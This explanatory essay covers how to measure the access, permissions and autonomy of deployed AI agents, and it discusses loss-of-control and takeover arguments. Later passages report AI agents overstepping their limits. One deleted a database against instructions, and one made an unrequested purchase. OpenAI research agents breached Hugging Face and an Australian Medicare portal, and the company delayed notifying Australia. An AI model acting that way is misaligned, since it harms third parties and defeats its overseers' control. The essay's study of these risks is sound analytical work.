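# Measuring the access, privileges and autonomy granted to deployed AI agents

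## What it means for an AI agent to hold authority

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Agents run commands on computers, edit companies' code, send email and spend money. An agent's authority is what it can change in the world, and it has three parts. Access covers the systems, data and accounts the agent can reach. Privileges, or permissions, are the operations someone has authorised it to perform on them. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing or approving each step. Measuring authority means counting or grading all three across the agents people use, and is separate from testing how well those agents perform.

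Agents are hard to count because researchers and companies do not agree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) dates the confusion to the 1970s and compares two current definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires the language model to direct its own process and tool use. A fixed script that calls a model once and then files a support ticket arguably meets the first definition but not the second, so two careful surveys of the same firm could report very different numbers. A broad definition of an AI agent, as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, omits the least when measuring authority.

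A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a web search or a payment. Action tools change something outside the agent, while other tools only read or analyse. Bucci and Lu draw a similar boundary in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. They write that a system exercises authority only when it commits resources or changes the state of its surroundings, not when it gives advice. A credential is a password, token or key that lets its holder act on a system or account. A server that checks a token often cannot tell whether a person or an agent presented it, which complicates measurement later on.

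Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside software. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compares it to a USB-C port, a single type of connector for many devices. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and about a year later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). According to the consortium, an MCP server is a program that lists the tools, data for the model to read, or reusable prompts it offers, and the application that runs the agent connects to the server and passes calls back and forth. An MCP server for a calendar might offer one tool that lists appointments and another that cancels them. Publishing a server doesn't give any agent authority,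 because someone still has to connect it and supply the credentials.

### Granted, exercised and effective authority

Suppose a developer at a small online shop installs a coding agent and asks it to fix some failing tests. She gives it a shell (a text interface for running commands on her machine), write access to the shop's code repository, and a cloud token (a credential for the rented servers that run the shop).

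Suppose a developer means to let an AI agent edit the code, run the tests, and read the server logs when something breaks. All of this is the agent's granted authority, even if it never opens a log. If the agent runs four hundred commands, changes thirty files and reads the logs twice in its first week, those actions are its exercised authority.

Its effective authority, meaning everything it could do, is much larger than either. The shell runs under the developer's own user account, so the agent can open any file she can, including one where she saved the password to the customer database. The repository feeds an automatic pipeline that publishes whatever reaches the main branch, so permission to edit code is in practice permission to edit the live shop. She made the token in a hurry and gave it administrator rights, so the agent can use it to delete the servers or issue new tokens. The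 agent inherited these powers without anyone deciding that it should have them.

An agent's exercised authority always lies within its effective authority, because the agent must have been able to do whatever it did. Activity logs therefore give a lower bound on effective authority, but not an upper bound. Exercised authority can, however, exceed granted authority. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes two incidents in which agents went past their instructions. One deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to modify the code. In the other, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, was meant only to find the cheapest option but bought the item, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before irreversible steps such as purchases. In both cases, only measuring effective authority beforehand would have shown that the action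 was possible. Granted authority can also exceed effective authority. An agent with permission to publish posts on a social media site cannot publish any if it has no way to reach the site.

A developer might give an agent administrator rights over a cloud account when she means only to let it read logs. An auditor reading the settings would record that she granted administrator rights, while she would say that she granted permission to read logs. Bucci and Lu note that a credential specifies a class of permitted actions but leaves out the purposes and conditions its issuer had in mind. Anyone who measures granted authority by reading settings, which is seldom avoidable at scale, will therefore get a figure somewhere between the intended grant and the effective authority. Bucci and Lu would not count the excess over the intended grant as authority, because they reserve the word for a legitimate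 right to act. A wider sense that includes any ability to act suits measurement better, because an agent can cause an accident without having a right to take the action.

### Context, affordances and permissions

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, addresses loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. Stix and colleagues focus on three factors outside the model, which the people deploying it can inspect and change today. They do not start from what the most dangerous models can do, because researchers have not settled which capabilities matter, what they consist of, or at what threshold they become dangerous.

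The first is deployment context, meaning what a system is used for and the environment it works in. In their military example, a system that transcribes archive documents and a system that helps select targets share an environment, but only the second is high-stakes. Affordances are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or the means to send email. Permissions are the authorisations that determine which actions the system may take through its affordances. For the coding agent, the shell and the connection to the cloud account are affordances, and a rule that the token may read logs but never delete servers would be a permission. The Playbook advises keeping both to the minimum the task requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. It singles out cloud credential management as an affordance that could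 let a system allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges, as the shop's administrator token would.

Affordances correspond roughly to access, and permissions to privileges. Deployment context determines how much a given piece of authority matters, though it is not part of that authority. A tally of agents with shell access counts an agent at an online shop the same as one at an electricity network. Of the two, the Playbook would include only the electricity network in its list of high-stakes settings, which also includes the military and AI research.

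The scheme does not treat autonomy separately. The Playbook treats weaker oversight as a result of permissions, since an agent with permission to run arbitrary code can do so without its overseer knowing. But oversight also depends on how developers configure the agent. Two developers can give the same agent the same shell, and one may confirm every command while the other turns on auto-approve, which lets actions go ahead without confirmation. Their agents have identical affordances and nearly identical permissions, but only the first developer can stop a harmful command before it runs. Autonomy therefore needs its own scale.

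### Five levels of autonomy

Graded scales of automation are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea vehicles and to the SAE levels of driving automation. For agents, it adopts the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. That paper grades autonomy by the role left to the user, who may be a person or another AI agent. The last column below applies its levels to the coding agent.

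| Level and user's role | Who plans and acts | Control the user keeps | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans; the agent helps on request | The whole workflow | Suggests the next line as the developer types |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan, and work in parallel | Edits the plan, takes over at any time | Repairs some tests while she repairs others |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences | Gives feedback, pauses the work, requests changes | Drafts a repair and asks which approach she prefers |
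| 4. Approver | The agent, except when it meets a blocker | Supplies credentials, signs off consequential actions | Stops before it publishes to the live shop |
| 5. Observer | The agent alone | Reads a log, has an emergency off-switch | Repairs and publishes; she reads about it afterwards |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision. They illustrate this by describing how an agent with the same model, tools, computer and request would proceed at each level of autonomy. Asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, the agent at level 1 suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 5, it returns a finished report with its own data analysis. These are hypothetical examples, not experiments, but an experiment is hardly necessary because a developer can make a strong agent ask before every step.

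They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and which depends in part on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised all day, so it has high autonomy, but it can change almost nothing. Autonomy level alone is therefore a poor measure of authority, since the coding agent at level 2 with an administrator token is more worrying than the calculator agent at level 5.

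Level numbers do not carry over from one scale to another. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines levels from A0 to A4. An agent that may take consequential actions only after human approval is at A2 on this scale, but its closest match on Feng's scale is level 4. An agent at A4 can delegate some of its authority to other agents, and Feng's five-level scale has no separate level for that power.

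The boundary between approver and observer is the hardest to measure, because it depends on what the person does with the approval prompt. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at level 4. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, cite earlier research in which users granted too much when prompts overwhelmed them. They also examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that these tended towards either frequent prompts for the user or automatic review by another AI model, with little transparency or user control. A developer who clicks "approve" four hundred times a week is formally an approver but may in practice be an observer. How often people let agents act without approval has to be measured from usage data, because it can't be inferred from the product's design.

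The check can also sit in the tool the agent calls. The MCP specification of July 2026 lets a tool pause mid-call and ask the user for confirmation. In the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the database company Supabase welcomed this as a way to check with the user before a query deletes data. If the shop's database tool worked like that, it would ask the developer to confirm before deleting data, even if the agent itself were set to "auto-approve".

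### Why a capability score gives none of the three

Stix and colleagues define an AI system's capabilities as the behaviours it can perform under ideal conditions. Benchmarks try to measure these capabilities. OSWorld, for instance, sets an agent 369 tasks in ordinary desktop and web applications and reports how many it completes. The coding agent's score would be the same whether its token gave access to one log file or the whole cloud account, and whether the developer confirmed every command or none. If she revoked the token, the agent would lose most of its power over the shop's servers, but its score would not change. The score leaves out what she allowed and what the agent did last week, and it cannot be used to determine effective authority because it does not record which credentials the agent holds.

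Capability still affects effective authority. The saved database password is useful only to an agent that can find it and work out what it opens, so a better model in the same setup may have more effective authority even if no setting changes. An audit of credentials shows the most an agent could do, and the agent's capability determines how much of that it can actually do. Someone who knows only how capable or how autonomous an agent is, however, knows very little about its authority.

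*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes measuring autonomy directly through an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator sets a success threshold and first runs the agent on benchmark tasks with no user involvement. If the agent passes, it is rated level 5. If it fails, a standby user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions, then by giving advice, and then with increasing involvement until the agent passes. The level of help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. This improves on a bare score, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that needs approval because its maker required it from one that needs help because it isn't capable enough. It also doesn't measure how much autonomy a developer permits the agent in deployment.

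### Stocks, flows and the sources of evidence

Some indicators of authority are stocks, measured at a point in time, such as the number of credentials agents hold or of self-driving vehicles in service. Others are flows, measured over a period, such as actions per day or payments per month. Granted and effective authority are stocks, while exercised authority is a flow. The two can change separately. The administrator token may sit unused for a year, adding to the stock but not to any flow, and then do all its damage in one command. A flow can also rise tenfold because one agent with one credential takes more actions. A raw count of actions also doesn't measure what *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls reversibility, since drafting an email and deleting a database each count as one action.

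Published figures often blur the distinction between stocks and flows. Model Context Protocol's July 2026 announcement listed close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits, and more than one billion downloads in total for both the TypeScript and the Python kit. The monthly number is a flow, and the total is that flow added up since the beginning. The total would not fall even if every developer stopped using the kits, so it does not measure current use. The stock relevant to authority is the number of live connections, with the credentials behind them, and download counts do not measure that.

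Five kinds of evidence supply nearly all the figures on agents' authority, and each is blind somewhere.

- Developers' usage records, the logs that AI companies keep of their own products, can show the coding agent's four hundred commands but not what its token would have allowed, nor anything that happens on a competitor's product.
- Public tool registries list the tools that anyone can connect to an agent, and miss both the private tools that companies build for themselves and whether anybody has connected the public ones.
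- Network measurements count agents' requests as they arrive at websites, and cannot see work that stays on a developer's machine or inside a company's systems.
- Surveys reach inside companies, but only as far as the respondent's knowledge goes, and a security manager cannot report an agent that an employee installed without telling anyone.
- Official statistics have the best samples and the clearest denominators, and they ask whether a firm uses AI, seldom what the AI has permission to do.

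## The case that authority matters before output grows

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that AI could well become dangerous before it speeds up growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. Forecasters at the time often dated the arrival of powerful AI by its effect on world output. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had defined a slow takeoff (a gradual transition to very powerful AI) as one in which world output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. Kokotajlo replied that danger and growth are separate effects of the same technology. If faster growth always came first, a sudden jump in the GDP figures governments already publish would be warning enough, and nobody would need to count credentials or approval prompts.

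### The point of no return

*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* argues that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, could come years before any AI system holds political power. For example, a laboratory might have a superhuman AI system safely contained but not know how to make it do what people want, while rivals are about to release their own. Or persuasion software might have damaged public debate so badly that nobody can get governments or AI developers to take the risk seriously.

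In another of his examples, which is much closer to the subject of delegated authority, companies have built many weak, narrow AI systems into the economy, and the systems earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to keep AI out of positions of power. Someone could still revoke every credential, but too many people profit from leaving the credentials in place.

Kokotajlo expects the point of no return to be a period in which people gradually lose influence, and he allows that it may have begun years ago. Treating it as a single date is a simplification, but it makes the comparison with growth much easier to follow.

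### Two dates and two lags

Let *c* be the year in which AI becomes capable of bringing about the point of no return, and *m* the number of years that then pass before it happens. Let *d* be the year in which AI becomes capable of speeding up world growth, and *n* the number of years before growth does speed up. By faster growth Kokotajlo means something unmistakable, such as 9% a year or more. The two dates are then:

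- point of no return: *P* = *c* + *m*
- faster growth: *G* = *d* + *n*

*P* comes before *G* whenever *c* − *d* is smaller than *n* − *m*. The dangerous capability can therefore arrive after the useful one and still take effect first, if the economy responds slowly enough.

Suppose, with invented dates, that AI able to speed up growth arrives in 2030, and that AI able to cause a point of no return arrives in 2033 and does so two years later, in 2035. If companies need ten years to reorganise around the 2030 systems, growth speeds up in 2040, five years too late to serve as a warning. If they need only three years, growth speeds up in 2033 and people get two years' notice. The AI is the same in both cases, so the order depends only on whether companies take more or less than five years to reorganise.

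*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates a related quantity, the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this time is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. If the growth lag followed the same estimate, it would have between a 25% and a 50% chance of being under five years, so the point of no return would come first with a probability of between 50% and 75%. This is a poor forecast because the other three numbers are made up, but it shows how much the result depends on a lag that nobody can estimate well.

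There are several reasons to expect a long growth lag. Companies have to design and test new products, build factories, and compete with established firms that have already paid their fixed costs. In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett quotes an economics textbook by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer may at first reduce output because adjusting to them is costly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that the economist Charles Jones expects only a modest effect on growth in the medium term, even though he accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly. A longer growth lag moves *G* later, but it is a reason to worry less only if the same obstacles also delay *P* by slowing down whatever leads to the point of no return.

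Kokotajlo reports in a later review of his own essay that Christiano remained unconvinced. Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so that companies could deploy them and speed up growth in the months or years before substantially better systems arrived. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* likewise says that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks have not appeared. However, Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* acknowledges that most economic data still looks ordinary.

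Kokotajlo's main point doesn't depend on his being right in this dispute. Anyone who expects the two dates to fall close together has to argue both that the two sets of capabilities are tightly related and that the lags are similar. He calls his arguments inconclusive and accepts that the point of no return could coincide with faster growth or come years after it. In the later review, he says the point of no return will probably come first. That stronger claim depends on how plausible his scenarios are.

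### How the danger could come first

Kokotajlo lists nine possibilities, the last of which is "unknown unknowns". The table gives the main ones, and its last column, added here, shows whether the authority people give to deployed agents would rise noticeably beforehand.

| Scenario | Why output lags | Would agents' authority rise first? |
|---|---|---|
| AI goes very quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well and cheaply | The economy has no time to adjust | Probably not, for the same reason |
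| AI agents carry out a political or military takeover | One system costing a million dollars a day may be enough, while automating many jobs needs cheap AI | Only if officials or armed forces had let agents act for them |
| An AI system, or people using one, persuades those in power that its safeguards are good enough | Winning an argument is easier than transforming an economy | No, since advice needs no action tools |
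| Rival superpowers keep their best AI to themselves | The technology isn't for sale | Perhaps, but not in any public data |
| Persuasion tools ruin collective reasoning | Damage to public debate need not raise output | No |
| Someone causes a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose | Destruction may be quicker or easier than growth | Not necessarily |
| AI speeds up research so much that several generations of tools arrive before the first affects output | The growth lag outlasts each generation | Possibly, inside research laboratories |

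Kokotajlo argues that the number of scenarios is evidence because any one of them would be enough to cause the point of no return, so each additional scenario can make the earliest date earlier but not later. This argument is reasonable, although the scenarios aren't independent. Several of them require AI that is both very capable and badly controlled, so if developers solve the control problem, they rule out all of those scenarios at once.

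He also offers a historical precedent, in which Europeans gained power before output growth sped up. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans from ports and harbour forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. World output was then still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Historians usually date the industrial revolution from about 1760, and growth only really picked up around 1850. In the year 1000 it was unclear which culture, if any, would dominate the world, but by 1700 it was fairly clear, and non-Europeans could do little about it. Conquest could also be quick, as Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years.

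Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, because other cases may fit AI better and nothing in it clearly corresponds to an AI system with the wrong goals. He also takes seriously an objection that Christiano raised to the precedent. One weakness is that world output can obscure what is happening in the leading countries. Rough estimates put Britain's population growth at about 0.4% a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times its rate over the previous five centuries. An observer in 1700 who tracked the leading countries might have noticed something unusual. The precedent is therefore weaker evidence against economic indicators in general than against world output.

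The number of ports and forts is the closest this history has to a measure of authority, and it rose before world output accelerated. But Europeans took much of that authority by force, while companies willingly give agents their credentials.

### Three objections

In another version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo answers three objections, one of which is that GDP is at least concrete and easy to measure, while every alternative is also imperfect. He replies that an imprecise definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one. This is a fair point about definitions, but a warning sign has to be measurable. He is optimistic about finding better proxies but doesn't develop one.

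Another objection is that profitable uses of AI will surely come before the point of no return, so one could watch the market value of AI companies instead. Kokotajlo largely agrees, calling market value a significantly better proxy than world output. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so they can move years before production does. A measure of authority, such as a count of agents' credentials, therefore has to be more informative than share prices, not just GDP.

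The strongest objection is that AI can be economically useful in far more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so we should expect some growth first. Kokotajlo replies that isolated uses would not accelerate world output. AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and he thinks that by then it might well have automated enough to enable at least one route to a point of no return. The 30% is an illustration, and his reply shows only that a point of no return could come before output accelerates. How likely that is depends on which tasks AI learns first.

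### How people could hand over influence gradually

In most of Kokotajlo's scenarios, some person or AI system is trying to win. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone trying to take it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well at present partly because people steer them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, but more because these systems need people. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes, labour and military service has to keep them productive and reasonably content. States that live off oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

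If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. People without wages have less to spend, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to them. These changes reinforce one another, since companies that gain from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying for more of it. Attempts to repair one system can strain another. For instance, generous public payments to displaced workers would leave them dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them.

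Kulveit and colleagues think competition would drive the process, because companies that insist on strict human oversight would lose ground to those that let AI systems decide. The online shop's developer might want to confirm every command, but if a rival shop turns on auto-approve and releases improvements twice as fast, she will feel pressure to do the same. Human control over the economy could shrink this way even if no developer or AI system wants it to and each agent does exactly what its user asked.

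Kokotajlo's objection to GDP is that growth arrives too late. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage at which growth has arrived and looks like good news, because people may be getting richer through investments or government transfers while they make a shrinking share of the decisions. GDP could be measured accurately without showing this loss of influence. They therefore propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, along with two measures of exercised authority: the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and the amount of money that AI spends without supervision.

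Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas historically people have organised and fought over new technologies and sometimes changed their course. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and who think intervention is possible. But they explain at length how resistance could fail and say much less about how it could succeed. Jedlička's criticism therefore lowers the probability that the process runs to its end, but does not refute the mechanism.

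Transferring authority to AI is also a long way from permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path into four steps: a transfer of important authority to AI, an erosion of people's ability to direct events, the loss of any realistic means of restoring that ability, and permanent disempowerment. Each step needs its own argument. A company that delegates purchasing to an agent has taken only the first step, and may keep both the right and the practical ability to reverse it.

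### Whether authority gives an earlier warning

Both arguments support the conclusion that GDP can be a late or misleading sign of danger, but they don't show that measures of authority would be an early one. Let *A* be the year in which measured authority passes a level that people would treat as a warning, and *r* the number of years they need to collect the figures and respond. The measure is useful only if *A* + *r* comes before *P*. Kokotajlo's argument is about whether *P* comes before *G*, and it places no constraint on *A*.

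In the earlier case, the point of no return is 2035 and growth speeds up in 2040. If authority passes the warning level in 2031 and people need two years to respond, they have two years to spare. If it passes that level in 2034, they are a year too late. Either way, GDP growth speeds up too late to serve as a warning.

The missing premise is that people hand over the authority that matters where others can observe it, and well before they lose the ability to take it back. The gradual route fits this premise best, because the handover itself is the danger. Even so, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. A person would still approve each step then, so measures of autonomy might barely change while influence shifted. Most of the scenarios in the table fit the premise badly because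 they involve persuasion, secrecy or speed.

It is also unclear what level of authority should count as a warning. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question the tipping points beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says people may not notice subtle losses of control until they have already ceded authority, but suggests that long-running studies might reveal the trend in time. A rising count shows the direction of change, but without a known threshold it can't show how much time remains.

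Nobody can test the premise directly, because a point of no return happens at most once and the result would come too late to use. Smaller observations could still count against it. If the most serious AI incidents kept coming from systems with little measured authority, such as chatbots that only give advice, the counts would be tracking the wrong thing. If output in an industry regularly rose before its companies gave agents more authority, the counts would lag behind the output statistics they were meant to precede. Evidence that companies routinely and easily withdraw authority from agents would make a high count much less alarming.

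The claim about competition is easier to check. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind, and researchers could test this by comparing them with similar companies that let agents act alone. If the closely supervised companies grew just as fast over several years of using capable agents, companies would be under much less pressure to give agents authority.

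## The case that slow adoption limits what AI can do

Kokotajlo worries that the economy will respond to AI too slowly to give a warning. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, see the same slowness as mostly good news. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect it to change society profoundly but over decades. In a later guide on their newsletter of the same name, they explain that they would expect this pace even if AI capabilities kept advancing rapidly. How capable a new model is therefore neither supports nor refutes their view. Evidence about what people let AI systems do can count against it.

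### Invention, application and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of AI methods, their application in products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations take up those products. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. He gives language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Early adoption is individuals using the editor to make simple apps, and adaptation might eventually mean extremely personalised software.

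They distinguish the stages because progress at one doesn't remove the obstacles at the next. A better model can reach the online shop's developer overnight, but she still has to learn which repairs she can trust it with. Larger organisations have to reorganise their work, and legislators sometimes have to change the law, which takes collective action. The guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

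They argue that most adoption figures count who has access to a product, not who uses it or for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but this includes transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These corrections are fair, but the figures are now old, and they cover people asking chatbots for help. They don't measure how many agents hold credentials.

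Kapoor and Narayanan have since acknowledged that agents can do much more. In May 2026 they and three colleagues reviewed Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. They found large gaps in Google's account, but accepted that it added to growing evidence that agents can work nearly autonomously for very long periods on certain tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan see this as progress in capability only. People may still allow agents much less autonomy than the models can handle, a gap that researchers call the deployment overhang.

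### Why costly mistakes slow adoption

Adoption is slowest where errors have serious consequences. Prospect describes two of their examples. Systems for predicting sepsis in hospitals often failed in real use, and self-driving cars took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. A product that works most of the time may be good enough for drafting emails, but not for predicting sepsis or driving a car.

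Kapoor and Narayanan also co-wrote a paper that, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), calls for developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability is lagging. Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a twenty-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time, if the errors are independent. A company that has to pay for the failures in the other 18% has good reason to keep a person in charge of approvals.

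This limit holds only if the people who give agents authority also face the consequences of mistakes. Doctors face malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices, but almost nothing comparable stops a developer at a small software company from turning on auto-approve. Competition may push her to do so, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. Slow adoption in hospitals is therefore weak evidence that software companies will also adopt slowly.

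### Power as something people grant

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish describes how their essay contrasts two accounts of how rising capability could lead to loss of control. People who expect superintelligence assume that a more capable system is more or less automatically more powerful, so they concentrate on keeping control of it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, power also depends on human decisions, because companies and regulators determine who uses a system and under what constraints. They argue that many of the limits on AI are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

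*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* similarly argues that the president of the United States is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, not because he is exceptionally intelligent. The argument is persuasive for positions that depend on other people's cooperation, but less so for computer security, where a sufficiently skilled attacker can sometimes gain access without permission.

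If an AI system's power depends on what people allow it to do, they can control it without first solving alignment, the problem of making it pursue the goals they intend. Least privilege, auditing, monitoring and fail-safes are familiar tools for doing this. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that this kind of control doesn't seem particularly hard and requires no scientific breakthroughs.

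### Christiano's slow takeoff

Christiano also expects AI to transform the world before it becomes extremely dangerous, but he expects this to happen much faster. As AI Impacts quotes it, his definition of a slow takeoff has world output double in four years before it first doubles in one, and likewise in eight years before it doubles in two. In annual growth rates:

- doubling in eight years takes about 9% a year
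- doubling in four years takes about 19%
- doubling in two years takes about 41%
- doubling in one year takes 100%

"Slow" here still means unprecedented growth. For comparison, output growing at 3% a year takes more than twenty years to double. The growth is called slow in contrast to a jump straight from ordinary to explosive growth.

Christiano used growth as a measure because much faster growth would be one of the simplest effects of very powerful AI to observe. He thought it was a good indicator of the other effects, including large military advantages. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he says the disagreement is about what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI. He expects weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then. If he is right, a dangerous system would enter an economy already full of capable AI, and people would have had time to notice.

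The proxy has a weakness even if AI progresses smoothly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of world output and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. Total output grows by about 4% in the fifth year, which looks like a good ordinary year, and by about 30% in the tenth. The AI part grew at the same rate throughout, but it was too small to affect the total much until late.

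Regulation can also hold growth down while AI becomes more capable. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* considers a world in which governments keep AI from transforming housing or medicine, and very strong AI tools exist without making everybody rich. It asks which measures would have shown computers replacing typists, since GDP did not. One candidate for such a measure today is the amount of authority given to AI agents.

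### What the view implies about a misaligned AI

The claim is that an AI system with goals its developers didn't intend can cause lasting harm only through what it can reach and change. If it has few credentials and little control of production systems, it has few ways to cause such harm. People can then limit the danger by withholding permissions, even if they never find out what its goals are.

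This argument needs two premises. The first is that people hand over authority slowly, which the evidence on diffusion supports for at least some industries. The second is that a system's effective authority stays close to its granted authority, so that what people permit limits what the system can do. Slow diffusion is not evidence for the second premise.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the economic argument from the safety argument more clearly than many people who cite them. Their guide describes the two as largely separate and says that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. They are more explicit in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), where they use slow diffusion to support only their prediction about jobs. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new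 capability, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. They recommend resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as helping hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws.

They were writing about human attackers, but an AI agent that breaks into a system doesn't have to wait for adoption either, and this actually happened in the summer of 2026.

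### Agents in systems nobody had opened to them

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack by unknown autonomous agents. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the agents were its own, according to Fortune (2026). In a later summary, OpenAI says that the incident happened while it was evaluating several models' cybersecurity skills and mainly involved a research model it had never released. The models, running with reduced safeguards, gained internet access and entered third-party systems in ways that conflicted with the goals of their tasks. They reached a live production environment at Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

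OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, and traced the behaviour back more than two months, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several warning signs. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations, published their own analysis and warned that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

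The Australian case came first but became public later. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer. In a notice to the government, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI said that the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access.

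OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but didn't notify the government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Government systems hadn't detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving misaligned agents.

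### How far the incidents count against the claim

A defender of the view can reply that both cases were contained. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare breach relatively minor. The portal was separate from the main Medicare system, and the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Keeping patient records elsewhere was a limit on access, and it seems to have worked. The government then arranged to move the portal's data to a better-protected platform, much as advocates of resilience would recommend.

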